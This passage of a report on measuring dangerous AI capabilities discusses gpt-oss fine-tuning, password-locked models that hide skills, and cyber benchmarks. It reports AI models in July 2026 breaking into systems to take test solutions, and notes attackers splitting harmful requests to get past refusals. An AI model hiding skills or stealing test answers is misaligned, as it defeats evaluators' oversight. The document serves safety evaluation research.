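OpenAI also wanted to know how much risk releasing gpt-oss would add when other open-weight models were already available. The retrained model was generally the best of the open-weight models in biology, though often by a small margin. Without its browser, the released version usually scored about the same as at least one other open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological capabilities, and this finding contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

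The comparison was uneven, because they did not retrain the rival models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They compared the advice-assisted capability of gpt-oss with something close to the uniform capability of the others. Since $A$ is never smaller than $U$,

$$A(\text{gpt-oss}) - U(\text{rival}) \;\ge\; A(\text{gpt-oss}) - A(\text{rival})$$

The left side is what the team measured, and the right side is the marginal risk from an attacker who can retrain either model. Suppose the retrained gpt-oss scores 50% on a test and an untouched rival scores 45%. If retraining would raise the rival to 52%, gpt-oss adds nothing for that attacker, even though it measured five points higher. The shortcut therefore makes a new model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer direction for a release decision. This holds only if the team found the best way to train gpt-oss; otherwise, the measured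 difference could be too small.

The same shortcut understates the absolute risk from open-weight models, because nobody measured the rival models' worst-case capabilities. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little.

Models have become much more capable since the study. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. The UK AI Security Institute then tested the Astra models on its hardest simulated network, which has no planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, although a setup error gave it more initial access than intended. The Institute says open-weight models may reach comparable capability in 2027, according to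 Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. An attacker preparing today would start from a much better open-weight model than gpt-oss, so the 2025 scores are useful mainly as an example of the method.

### What METR asked for

OpenAI invited outside reviewers to comment on the experiments before the release. One was METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It published an account of its review in October 2025. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, saw an early draft about o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days.

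METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI followed most of the advice on drawing out the model's capabilities. For example, it added the protocols with inserted mistakes because METR had asked for training data that more closely resembled *ProtocolQA*, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. METR cared about that test because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI then used. But OpenAI adopted only two of METR's six proposals for additional tests.

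Another recommendation was to state the attacker's computing resources, expertise and data. METR had asked about "low-resource actors", but the published profile includes a seven-figure budget, so the term seems to be used broadly. Still, readers can now check the result against a stated attacker profile.

METR was less satisfied with the thresholds. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance but did not share them, so an outsider cannot tell how close the retrained gpt-oss came to them.

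METR notes in a footnote that the attacker profile leaves out a biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker, which might do major retraining of gpt-oss and then publish the new weights for others to build on. METR had not been asked to consider whether that would be dangerous.

The start-up doesn't have to intend any harm. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous skill could be a by-product of training for ordinary science. But they limit the budget to what one attacker would spend, and the start-up's budget could be many times larger. Someone who downloads its model gets that preparation for free, just as anyone could download Mandiant's password tables.

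The answer depends on whose spending counts towards the limit $c$ in $A(M, b \mid c, s)$. A $20 million retraining project exceeds a limit of a few million dollars on total work, but if $c$ covers only the attacker's own spending, the retrained model is allowed once somebody publishes it. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should consider the range of modified versions that might follow a release, which would include the start-up's. Testing that range is harder than testing one attacker with one budget, because the developer has to guess what other companies will find worth building.

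### Revealing a skill or teaching one

The gains in biology and the failure in hacking raise the question of what fine-tuning does. Sometimes it reveals a skill the model already has but doesn't show, and sometimes it has to teach the skill. An evaluator needs to know which, because a poor attacker can usually afford to reveal an existing skill, but teaching a new one may need data that few people have.

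*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies how to reveal skills a model already has. It counts a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the skill itself. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

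Researchers in one study hid models' skills on purpose, so that they would know what the models could really do. They trained a model that was good at programming, for example, to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Then they tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

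Results were less reliable without good examples. Reinforcement learning works only if the model occasionally succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. When the locked model imitated a partner that was very bad at mathematics, it rarely found a correct solution, and training recovered much less of the hidden skill. An evaluator who tried only this method might have concluded that the model couldn't do mathematics.

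These experiments are old and used artificial locks. In a toy version, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a naturally hidden skill might be harder to reach than one they had recently trained a model to use.

Models also hold knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers, so ordinary tests can miss it. The developers of *Evo 2*, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences, left some hazardous data out of its training set. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple statistical tool could still extract biologically relevant predictions from the model's internal activity without any fine-tuning, and that these were about as good as predictions from a model trained on unfiltered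 data.

### Measuring what training adds

With a real model, nobody has planted the skill, so the evaluator needs another way to tell revealing from teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Their measure adds up how much worse the model predicts each training answer, when it first meets it, than the finished model predicts new answers:

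$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's surprisal, in bits, on the $i$th correct answer just before training on it. The surprisal is three bits if the model gave the answer a probability of one in eight, and one bit if it gave a probability of one in two. $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average surprisal on examples not used in training.

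Suppose two models start at three bits per answer and finish at one. The first drops to one bit after a single example, so over four examples its excess above one bit totals $2 + 0 + 0 + 0$, or 2 bits. The second improves slowly over 1,000 examples and averages two bits per answer, so its excess totals 1,000 bits. Tests before and after training would show the same improvement for both, even though the first model seems to have needed only a reminder while the second had to learn something.

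A single example can have a large effect because it may show which task the trainer wants. The desired response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem". If a model can already give either answer, one example is enough to specify which is wanted. A skill made up of many separate facts takes more examples. If there are 100 facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to cover them all.

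*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models and reports that revealing a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, across arithmetic, reading, science questions and longer reasoning. The measure has some weaknesses as a safety test. Models often learn the required answer format first, which can look like a revealed skill. The total also depends on the training method, so poor training could make a skill the model already had look newly learned.

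### Thirteen numbers

Another approach is to limit how much of the model the trainer may change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it.

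Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained an adapter, a small set of numbers that modifies a model whose weights stay fixed. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of those numbers across the whole model. With an adapter of 13 numbers, taking up 26 bytes, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems.

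The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Morris and colleagues report a score of 76% for the untrained model in one set of results, but 88% in another, where they took the baseline from earlier work. Measured from 88%, the gain is less than four points. Harder problems are better evidence. Across six mathematics tests, training just 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%.

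The model must have learned most of the mathematics earlier, since 26 bytes can't hold much of it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the adapter may mainly have changed the model's style, for instance by making its solutions longer. Qwen's original training may also have included similar problems. Llama, a rival model, barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. These results all concern mathematics, so a dangerous skill might not fit into a similarly small file.

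### Advice size as a measure

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) turn size into a general measure in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task, for someone who has a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score $\delta$ with that model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P, \theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

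The program may contain a prompt, an adapter, or compressed examples with instructions for training on them, so these kinds of advice can be compared by program length. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length programs, and adapters for longer ones.

After initial training on large amounts of text, the tested models solved between 3% and 30% of the school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72%, but the smallest model's score kept rising until the program was about six gigabytes long, roughly as large as the model itself. Once the developer had trained a model further, extending the program beyond about a kilobyte did little to raise its score. The developer had already done most of the preparation, and everyone who downloads the finished model benefits from it.

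Nobody can compute the exact minimum, so each measured length is an upper limit on the true complexity. A shorter program might always exist.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the measure to assess open-weight releases. An evaluator would ask how much shorter the program for a dangerous task becomes once an attacker has the weights:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

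If the difference is small, the release doesn't make the task much easier in this sense. However, evaluators have no good way to estimate $C(T_\delta)$, the length of the shortest program that works without any model. Attackers also already have other models. To measure marginal risk, it would make more sense to compare the shortest program that uses the new model with the shortest one that uses the best model already available.

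### Small files can take long searches

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, which may take most of an attacker's effort.

The 13-number adapter, which takes up 26 bytes, is a good example. In each training run, Morris and colleagues had the model go through 7,500 problems three times and write four solutions to each problem every time, for a total of 90,000 solutions. They tried seven learning rates (settings for how large each adjustment should be) with three random starting points each. That makes 21 runs and about 1.9 million solutions for one adapter size. They also needed problems with known answers so that a program could mark the solutions automatically.

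The 26-byte adapter has $2^{208}$ possible values, too many to try one by one. The 24-byte string in Bernstein and Lange's attack on AES has fewer, $2^{192}$, yet nobody can find it. Training can find the adapter because there is feedback along the way. When a small change to the numbers helps, the model solves slightly more problems, and training can continue in that direction. A search for the AES string gets no such feedback, because changing one bit of the string scrambles the result completely.

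Some tasks give much quicker feedback than others. A computer can check answers to mathematics problems and capture-the-flag exercises in moments, while a laboratory procedure may take weeks to check. The model also has to succeed occasionally for feedback to begin, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

Running a short program can also take a lot of computation. A program that contains training examples has to fine-tune the model before it can answer anything. An attacker can fine-tune the model beforehand and save the result, but the saved file is larger than the program.

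A small size does matter once the search is over, because anyone could paste 26 bytes into a message, and everyone with the same model could then use the result of a single successful search.

### When fine-tuning supports an upper bound

Evaluators do malicious fine-tuning to try to set an upper bound on how dangerous a model is. Tse and colleagues regard it as necessary before publishing weights. It can greatly raise the lower bound that ordinary tests give, but the result is still only a lower bound on advice-assisted capability.

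To get an upper bound on the risk from some group of attackers, the evaluator has to argue that nobody in the group could do better than the evaluator's own team. OpenAI can argue this convincingly about most criminals, who don't have its training methods, staff or private data. The argument is weaker for a rival AI company or a government, and it doesn't cover the start-up in METR's footnote at all.

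Even a strong team may miss ways to improve a model's performance. Wallace and colleagues note that changes such as more varied data, specialised security software and scaffolds that divide work among several agents might have raised their scores. Their hacking data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Tse and colleagues list other methods that someone could use on downloaded weights, such as merging two models or training one to imitate another.

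If several different methods level off at about the same score, as happened with gpt-oss on hacking, that is some evidence of a ceiling. But in that case the same team chose all the methods and drew on much the same exercises, so the methods may all have missed the same improvements. A better scaffold might also fix the failures. An agent that mismanages its time could improve a lot with a program that tracks time for it.

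How well a low score bounds an attacker's capability also depends on why the score is low. If training on plenty of good examples doesn't produce the skill, the bound is fairly robust, because an attacker would probably have to teach the model the skill with better data or much more of it. If the evaluator had no good examples and used only reinforcement learning from a weak start, the model may already have the skill, and an attacker might need just one good example to bring it out.

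A safety margin can cover some of what the team missed. OpenAI argued that the retrained gpt-oss was mostly less capable than o3, and that o3 was below the threshold for High capability. The margin looked wide at the time for hacking, where every model failed the simulated network tests without hints. It was harder to judge for biology, because o3 had already beaten experts on most of the tests and OpenAI had not published its threshold.

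Any such bound also gets weaker over time, as training methods improve and people publish new data and scaffolds. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the test every few months and add safeguards if the result changes. Once a developer publishes the weights, a later test can only warn people, so the bound has to cover the preparation that attackers will be able to do while the model remains useful to them, including with methods invented after the test.

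## Lookup tables, hints and write-ups

Fine-tuning usually prepares a model for a whole class of tasks. An agent can also start with information about the specific target it will attack, and the extreme case is a table of every answer in the test. An agent with the flags for all 40 *Cybench* exercises would score 100% by looking up each exercise and submitting its flag, and so would a short program with the same table and no AI model.

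Any evaluator would throw that result out. But the case combines three questions that can have different answers:

- Is the test still valid? No, because the exercises stand in for other targets, and the table has no entries for those.
- Could an attacker have this information? Not about a system that nobody has broken into before. But criminals do trade lists of stolen passwords, and such a list is an answer table for real accounts.
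- What does the model add? Nothing, because the table works just as well without it.

Someone with stolen passwords is therefore a real threat, but keeping AI models away from them would not make the passwords any less useful.

Most leaks cover only part of a test. If an agent has the answers to a fraction $f$ of the exercises and solves a fraction $q$ of the others, its score is

$$s = f + (1-f)\,q$$

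An agent that scores 87.5% when 30 of 40 flags have leaked has solved only half of the other ten, but the evaluator can work this out only after discovering which flags leaked. Another remedy is to replace the flags. This makes a stored table useless, but an agent with a write-up (an account of how somebody solved the exercise) could still follow the same steps to the new flag.

In July 2026, AI models took test solutions from Hugging Face. CSIS reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained extra privileges and moved from system to system to reach the solutions. Any score they got with those solutions was invalid, but the break-in was strong evidence of hacking skill.

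### Blocked write-ups and permitted hints

When Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser for its hacking exercises, they had o3 search for every site with write-ups or source code for the exercises, repeated the search a few times, and blocked those sites. They also blocked any page that contained an exercise's flag or its name, unless the name was a common security term. They saw no cheating after that. For one biology test, they instead asked experts to write out laboratory protocols that nobody could find online.

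Blocking write-ups was right because the exercises stand in for systems that nobody has written up. A score earned with write-ups would measure how well the model follows a known solution. But the blocking may also have removed general tutorials, which are often on the same sites and which an attacker could use against a new target. The browser might therefore have helped a real attacker more often than it helped gpt-oss.

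The same team did allow hints in its simulated networks. Without them, every model scored zero, so the test could not show which was closest to succeeding. Hints can bring out those differences. In one network, the main difficulties were noticing a weakness in a web server and then realising what to do with the login details it exposed, so a hint about either would remove much of the task. A score with hints therefore shows what an agent could do with a knowledgeable partner, and even then the agents often made poor use of the hints.

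Write-ups of real flaws differ from write-ups of exercises. When researchers find a flaw in widely used software, they normally tell the developer, who publishes a repair. A description then goes into a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Many computers remain unrepaired for weeks or years. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage a one-day vulnerability. A zero-day is a flaw that the developers do not yet know about.

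The description of a one-day flaw is instance-specific advice, like the write-up of an exercise, but any attacker can read it and use it against every unpatched computer. Evaluators should therefore supply the description if they want to know how quickly attackers could exploit newly announced flaws, and withhold it if they want to know whether a model can discover flaws.

### With and without a description of the flaw

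Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 real flaws in open-source software, with and without the CVE description. The agent had a browser, web search, a terminal and up to five attempts at each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) with the description and one (7%) without it.

Without the descriptions, the agent identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of those five. The descriptions apparently helped it carry out attacks as well as choose where to look. With them, it exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended, so memory of old attacks probably doesn't explain its success.

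The short descriptions raised GPT-4's success rate by 80 percentage points, but nine weaker models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none of the flaws even with them. An evaluator who had tested the descriptions only on GPT-3.5 would have concluded that publishing them was harmless.

These results are now dated, and a better scaffold soon made up for some of the missing information. According to *xOffense* (2025), teams of GPT-4 agents in a follow-up study exploited 42% of 14 other flaws within five attempts, without being given descriptions of them. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, so the increase from 7% to 42% doesn't cleanly measure the scaffold's effect. But it suggests that task-specific advice, such as to use a team of agents specialised in different kinds of attack, can partly replace instance-specific advice.

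### Tests with several levels of information

*Cybench* offered hints as questions. In the exercise with the login page, the guided agent had to say which file contained the password and which contained the bug before it looked for the flag. Zhang and colleagues found that this guidance raised the success rate of four models, lowered it for three and made no difference to one. Each model had a single attempt at 40 exercises, so a change of one exercise, or 2.5 percentage points, could easily be chance. The guided agents also had five steps per question, while the unguided agents had 15 steps for the whole exercise. Every model failed the hardest exercise, even with guidance that pointed to the right technique.

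Later tests used real flaws. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications, with and without the public description of each flaw. The published scores conflict. The paper's results section gives best rates of 13% without the description and 25% with it, but its introduction gives 13% with it. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects results from this test, lists 10% without the description and 12.5% with it. The description probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

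One of the agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that, while exploring on its own, it sometimes came across a flaw that was easier to exploit than the one described. An attacker could discard an unhelpful hint, but an agent with the hint in its prompt may follow it anyway, so evaluators should keep the better of the results with and without the hint.

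Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, defined four levels of information for the test that Yang and colleagues later used:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code before the repair |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the flaw |
| 2 | All of that, plus a record of where the program crashes |
| 3 | All of that, plus the repair and the repaired code |

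Evaluators disagree about which level is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 because it resembles a developer's task of reproducing a problem from a bug report. It treats levels 2 and 3 as leaking parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues regard level 3 as a realistic one-day setting, since attackers routinely study patches to find the flaws they fix.

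Level 3 is the better choice for testing what an attacker could do. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the level 1 descriptions by rephrasing the message that a programmer had attached to the repair. An attacker who could read that message could normally read the repair too, which in half the cases changed no more than seven lines. A level 1 test therefore leaves out the repair, which most attackers at that stage would have, although they might lack the crash record.

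*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Agents received no information about the flaw, its general category, the category and the title of the bug report, or the full report. Agents given the full report also received any details they needed, such as account identifiers, and a program that checked for success, so the report alone did not cause the whole improvement.

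The early results at the lowest and higher levels of information were:

| Test | Agent | Attempts | Nothing about the flaw | With a description, report or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5 | 7% | 87% |
| *Cybench* | GPT-4o | 1 | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| *Cybench* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| *CVE-Bench* (results section) | Best agent | 5 | 13% | 25% |
| *CyberGym*, levels 0 and 1 | GPT-4.1 | 1 | 3.5% | 9.4% |
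| *BountyBench* | Codex with o3 | 3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| *BountyBench* | Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 5.0% | 67.5% |

The ranking of the *BountyBench* agents changed as they received more information. Codex with o3 found the most flaws unaided, but when the agents had full reports, it came fourth of eight and the custom Claude agent came first. Defenders worried about undiscovered flaws would therefore have considered a different agent most dangerous than defenders worried about slow patching.

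At level 0 of *CyberGym*, the agent may look for any flaw, but it gets no credit for one that the repair did not fix, so the score can understate what it found. Wang and colleagues confirmed that some of the findings scored as failures were previously unknown flaws.

### How much a short hint can be worth

In *BountyBench*, telling the agents only the category of a flaw raised the total rewards for the flaws they found, added up over all eight agents, from $9,700 to $18,705. But there are fewer than 1,000 categories, so an attacker without the hint could run the agent once for each. Zhang and colleagues make this point by comparing the hint to extra computing during the attack.

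The argument applies to any short hint. If a hint has $m$ possible values, an attacker who tries all of them will include the right one, with up to $m$ times the online work. A hint that names one of 1,000 categories therefore reduces the online work by at most a factor of 1,000. A flag of 20 random letters has about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible values, so nobody could guess it. Most descriptions of flaws fall between these two cases. Trying every value takes many attempts, so even a small hint is valuable against a target that allows only one attempt.

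This gives evaluators a rough way to compare hints with online budgets. If a model with 1,000 times the budget doesn't need the category, supplying it helps a rich attacker little, though it may make the attack possible for someone with $50.

### Scores on current models

Most of these tests have since become too easy for the strongest models. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved every *Cybench* exercise on the first attempt without hints. *CyberEvolver* lists a February 2026 score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 flaws in *CVE-Bench*, without descriptions or source code. Descriptions could raise that score by at most ten points, so the test can no longer show whether they help a strong model.

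The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on *CyberGym* in April 2026. depthfirst adds that several companies now claim more than 90%, but that most still publish only level 1 results. At that level the agent receives a description of each flaw, so these scores are not evidence that it could have found the flaws itself. Measuring how much the description contributed would take a level 0 run of the same model with the same budget.

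The level 1 scores also contain some errors. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, judged that 22.4% of the tasks had inconsistent materials, such as a description that did not match the flaw behind the recorded crash. Of the 1,286 tasks that GLM-5.3 had passed (a score of 85.3%), they found 89 in which the model seemed to have triggered a flaw other than the intended one, and ten in which the evidence was unclear. Counting only the tasks where it was confirmed to have triggered the intended flaw lowers the score to 78.8%. The lower score is the better measure of whether the model used the description, but the higher one may be the better guide to danger, because a different flaw would be just as useful to an attacker.

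Two agents at the same information level can also differ in how much task-specific advice they bring. Tencent (2026), the Chinese technology company, scored 84.0% at level 1 with a system built for security analysis around GLM-5.1. The model's developer had reported 68.7% using Claude Code, a general coding agent. Both results count as level 1 because the agents had the same descriptions, but the scores differ by about 15 points. Some of the gap may come from unequal online budgets, since the two companies ran the tests separately.

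### A four-cell comparison

Most of these experiments compare an agent with and without information. They measure what the information adds to the model. To find out what the model adds to the information, the evaluator also needs to test attackers who have no model. Here are some invented success rates for an attacker with a fixed amount of time:

| | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
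| Without the model | 1% | 30% |
| With the model | 5% | 45% |

The model adds 4 percentage points for an attacker without the advice and 15 points for an attacker who has it. The difference between those gains is the interaction:

$$(45 - 30) - (5 - 1) = 11$$

These 11 points come from combining the model with the advice. The advice might, for example, explain a flaw in terms that the model understands but the attacker doesn't. There is no correct way to credit the points to either one alone, and an evaluator doesn't need one. A decision about the model depends on whether the attackers already have the advice, because releasing the model adds 15 points if they do and four if they don't.

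An evaluator who tested only the bottom row would see the success rate rise from 5% to 45% and might report a 45% risk from the model, even though 30 of those points would remain without it. Testing only the left column would lead to the opposite error, because it would miss most of the model's help to a well-informed attacker.

With the answer table, the interaction is negative. The table raises success to 100% with or without the model, so the model's contribution falls from 4 points to zero:

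$$(100 - 100) - (5 - 1) = -4$$

Advice can therefore either increase what a model adds or make the model unnecessary, and only the four cells together can show which.

The model's apparent importance also depends on the scale used. In the first table, the model makes success five times as likely for an attacker without advice but only one and a half times as likely for an attacker with it, so by this measure the advice makes the model less important. Percentage points are usually a better measure of harm because they give the number of extra successes. Over 1,000 attempts, the model would cause 40 extra successes without the advice and 150 with it.

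### Marginal risk and control groups

The gain from adding the model within one column is its marginal risk for attackers in that column. Attackers already have the internet, so some biology studies, called uplift trials, compare people who have only the internet with people who also have a model.

CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with an internet-only control group. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the control group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have, a gain of 24 percentage points. If 50% of the control group had succeeded, about 82% of the model group would have, a gain of 32 points. Converting the odds ratio into a number of extra successes therefore requires the control group's success rate.

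Carrying out a protocol is also different from writing one. A trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether participants completed several stages of laboratory work. The effect may not have been zero, and the models are now old, but the result shows why evaluators have to choose the outcome they measure as carefully as the control group.

Internet access only roughly matches the "advice" column, because participants in the control group must do their own searching within the time limit, which is online effort. A prepared attacker might arrive with a folder of the most useful documents, selected by an expert. The model might then add less, because the folder already answers questions people would have asked the model, or more, because the model could help them apply documents they would otherwise not understand. A trial could settle this by adding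 two groups that receive the folder, one with the model and one without.

Hacking tests rarely include a human control group, but two papers give some idea of how long the work takes people. *CyberGym* cites a finding that security experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports. The *CVE-Bench* team needed five to 24 hours per flaw, including the time to set up the vulnerable application. An expert with a public report and a free day would therefore often succeed without a model.

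For such an expert, the model mainly saves time and money. Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit costs $8.80 with GPT-4 and $25 with a human expert, assuming the expert works for half an hour at $50 an hour. If the expert needs five hours instead, the human cost rises to $250, which is about 28 times the model's cost rather than about three times. A comparison of success rates would not show this saving if there were no time limit, but with a one-hour limit the saving would appear as a large difference in success.

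### Excluding outside help

Wei and colleagues allowed their attacker no outside help, because outside knowledge makes it unclear whether the model or the other source contributed to the risk. That distinction also matters in disputes about legal liability. The agent could learn only from its own attempts and whether each one had succeeded. The researchers even dropped a common step in self-training, in which the model receives hints on tasks it has failed.

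Wei and colleagues accept that real attackers face no such restriction and could add a web browser, or study the agent's failures and rewrite its prompt by hand. They defend their results as a warning about less sophisticated attackers, who could improve an agent without any expertise of their own. Those attackers would still need practice exercises with checkable answers. In the experiment, these came from the organisers of a school competition, which is also a kind of outside help.

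Uncertainty about who contributed what is a good reason to add a control group, but a weaker one to leave out the advice. In the invented example, leaving out the advice would credit the model with 4 points, although the model adds 15 for an attacker who has the advice. In the answer table case, the same exclusion would credit the model with 4 points when the model adds none. The bias can go in either direction, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by adding a safety margin.

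Exclusion does require fewer resources. Filling in the top row of the table may take dozens of human participants, and the results would go out of date as public information improved. An evaluator who can fill in only the left column still gets a useful measure of what the model contributes by itself, but should not use it to estimate what attackers with a search engine can do.

### Who wrote the advice

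Experts wrote most of the instance-specific advice in these experiments, and its effect varied widely. Full bug reports greatly improved every agent's performance in *BountyBench*, while the guiding questions in *Cybench* helped some models and hindered others. This is probably because a bug report explains the flaw and lists the steps to reproduce it, whereas many of the *Cybench* questions only indicate what to look for.

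Advice from other models has had equally mixed results. Training on other agents' successful runs greatly helped Qwen 3.5 but not gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the runs might be too unlike gpt-oss's own way of working, so they had gpt-oss reword each message before training on it, but this did not help either.

A model can also produce its own advice, as Wei and colleagues' agent did in self-training. Xu and colleagues' mathematics experiments suggest that such advice is limited by what the model can already do at least sometimes.

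These experiments don't show that one kind of author gives better advice than another, because they also differ in the model and in the form and amount of advice. A fair comparison would give the same agent notes of equal length from an expert, a stronger model and itself, and test each set of notes on the same unseen targets with the same online budget.

The source of the advice affects how an evaluator should assign the risk. If a model writes its own useful advice, anyone with the model and enough computing time can get the same benefit, so that benefit is part of the model's capability. Expert advice requires a willing expert or a published source. Advice from a stronger model requires access to that model, which may be available only through a company that watches for misuse.

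That last condition may be weaker than it looks. Suppose an open-weight model succeeds in 20% of attacks alone and in 40% with general notes from a stronger hosted model (again, invented figures). The hosted model might refuse to carry out the attacks but agree to write the notes, which could pass for teaching material. Tests of either model alone would then miss the 40%. Wallace and colleagues allowed for a related problem, that attackers can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, by using a version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what attackers could get from o3. But they compared this version with gpt-oss and did not combine the two. A test of the combination would need one model to prepare the advice and the other to use it.

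## Attacker budgets in frameworks, rules and security standards

The rules a developer works under determine whether it has to run a test like that, with one model preparing and another attacking. These rules mostly concern elicitation and rarely mention preparation, so an evaluator has to infer how well prepared the imagined attacker is.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed public rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones.

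The glossary defines elicitation as technical work that lets testers measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This is close to constructivity. Bernstein and Lange's 24-byte string for attacking AES exists, but nobody is likely to find it, so an attack that needs it would not count under this definition. However, the definition does not specify who must be able to attain the capability or how long they have.

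Appendix 3.2 partly fills this gap. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid understating a model's capabilities. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, scaffolding, tools and changes to test-time compute (the computing a model uses while it works on a task). Companies must also at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the model's expected use, including any scaffolds they know people already use with similar models.

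The first two requirements are both minimums, so the higher one applies. A company has to do state-of-the-art elicitation even if the attacker in its scenario is a novice with a chat account who could not. If its scenario includes a foreign intelligence service, which might go beyond the state of the art, the company has to match that. Companies write their own scenarios, though, so one can lower the second minimum, but not the first, by leaving out the intelligence service.

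The Code also deals with answer tables. It requires test results to have internal validity, and its glossary suggests keeping test data out of training as one way to achieve this. The Code has no similar rule about public descriptions of real flaws, so the company's scenario determines whether the attacker has them.

A test can include only as much preparation as evaluators have time for. The Code gives at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most risks and test methods, while someone who has downloaded a model's weights may have years. The Code also requires adequate computing, staff and engineering support, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

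Companies have to allow for that difference with a safety margin that covers both under-elicitation and improvements in capability after the test, but the Code doesn't specify the margin's size. Companies must also report how they elicited the model's capabilities and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing it would no longer hold. If further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do, they have to update the report. For their most capable models, they generally have to update it every six months anyway.

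### A million-euro attacker

The Code gives figures for an attacker's resources only for a different purpose, protecting model weights from theft. Companies must guard against groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Such a group has "major pre-existing cyberattack infrastructure" but no existing access to the company.

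The €1 million covers only the operation itself, so servers and tools that the group built for earlier attacks don't count against it. But the group cannot start with a working login to the company's systems. In this report's terms, the profile allows task-specific preparation at no charge but excludes an important kind of instance-specific preparation.

Suppose the infrastructure cost €5 million (an invented figure) and the group uses it for 20 operations. Each operation's share is €250,000, so an operation with the full €1 million budget costs €1.25 million in total. If the group used the infrastructure only once, the total would be €6 million. Both groups fit the profile. Leaving out the infrastructure cost is sensible when planning a defence, because a group that already has its tools can use them however much they cost. But it means the profile includes much richer attackers than the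 €1 million figure suggests.

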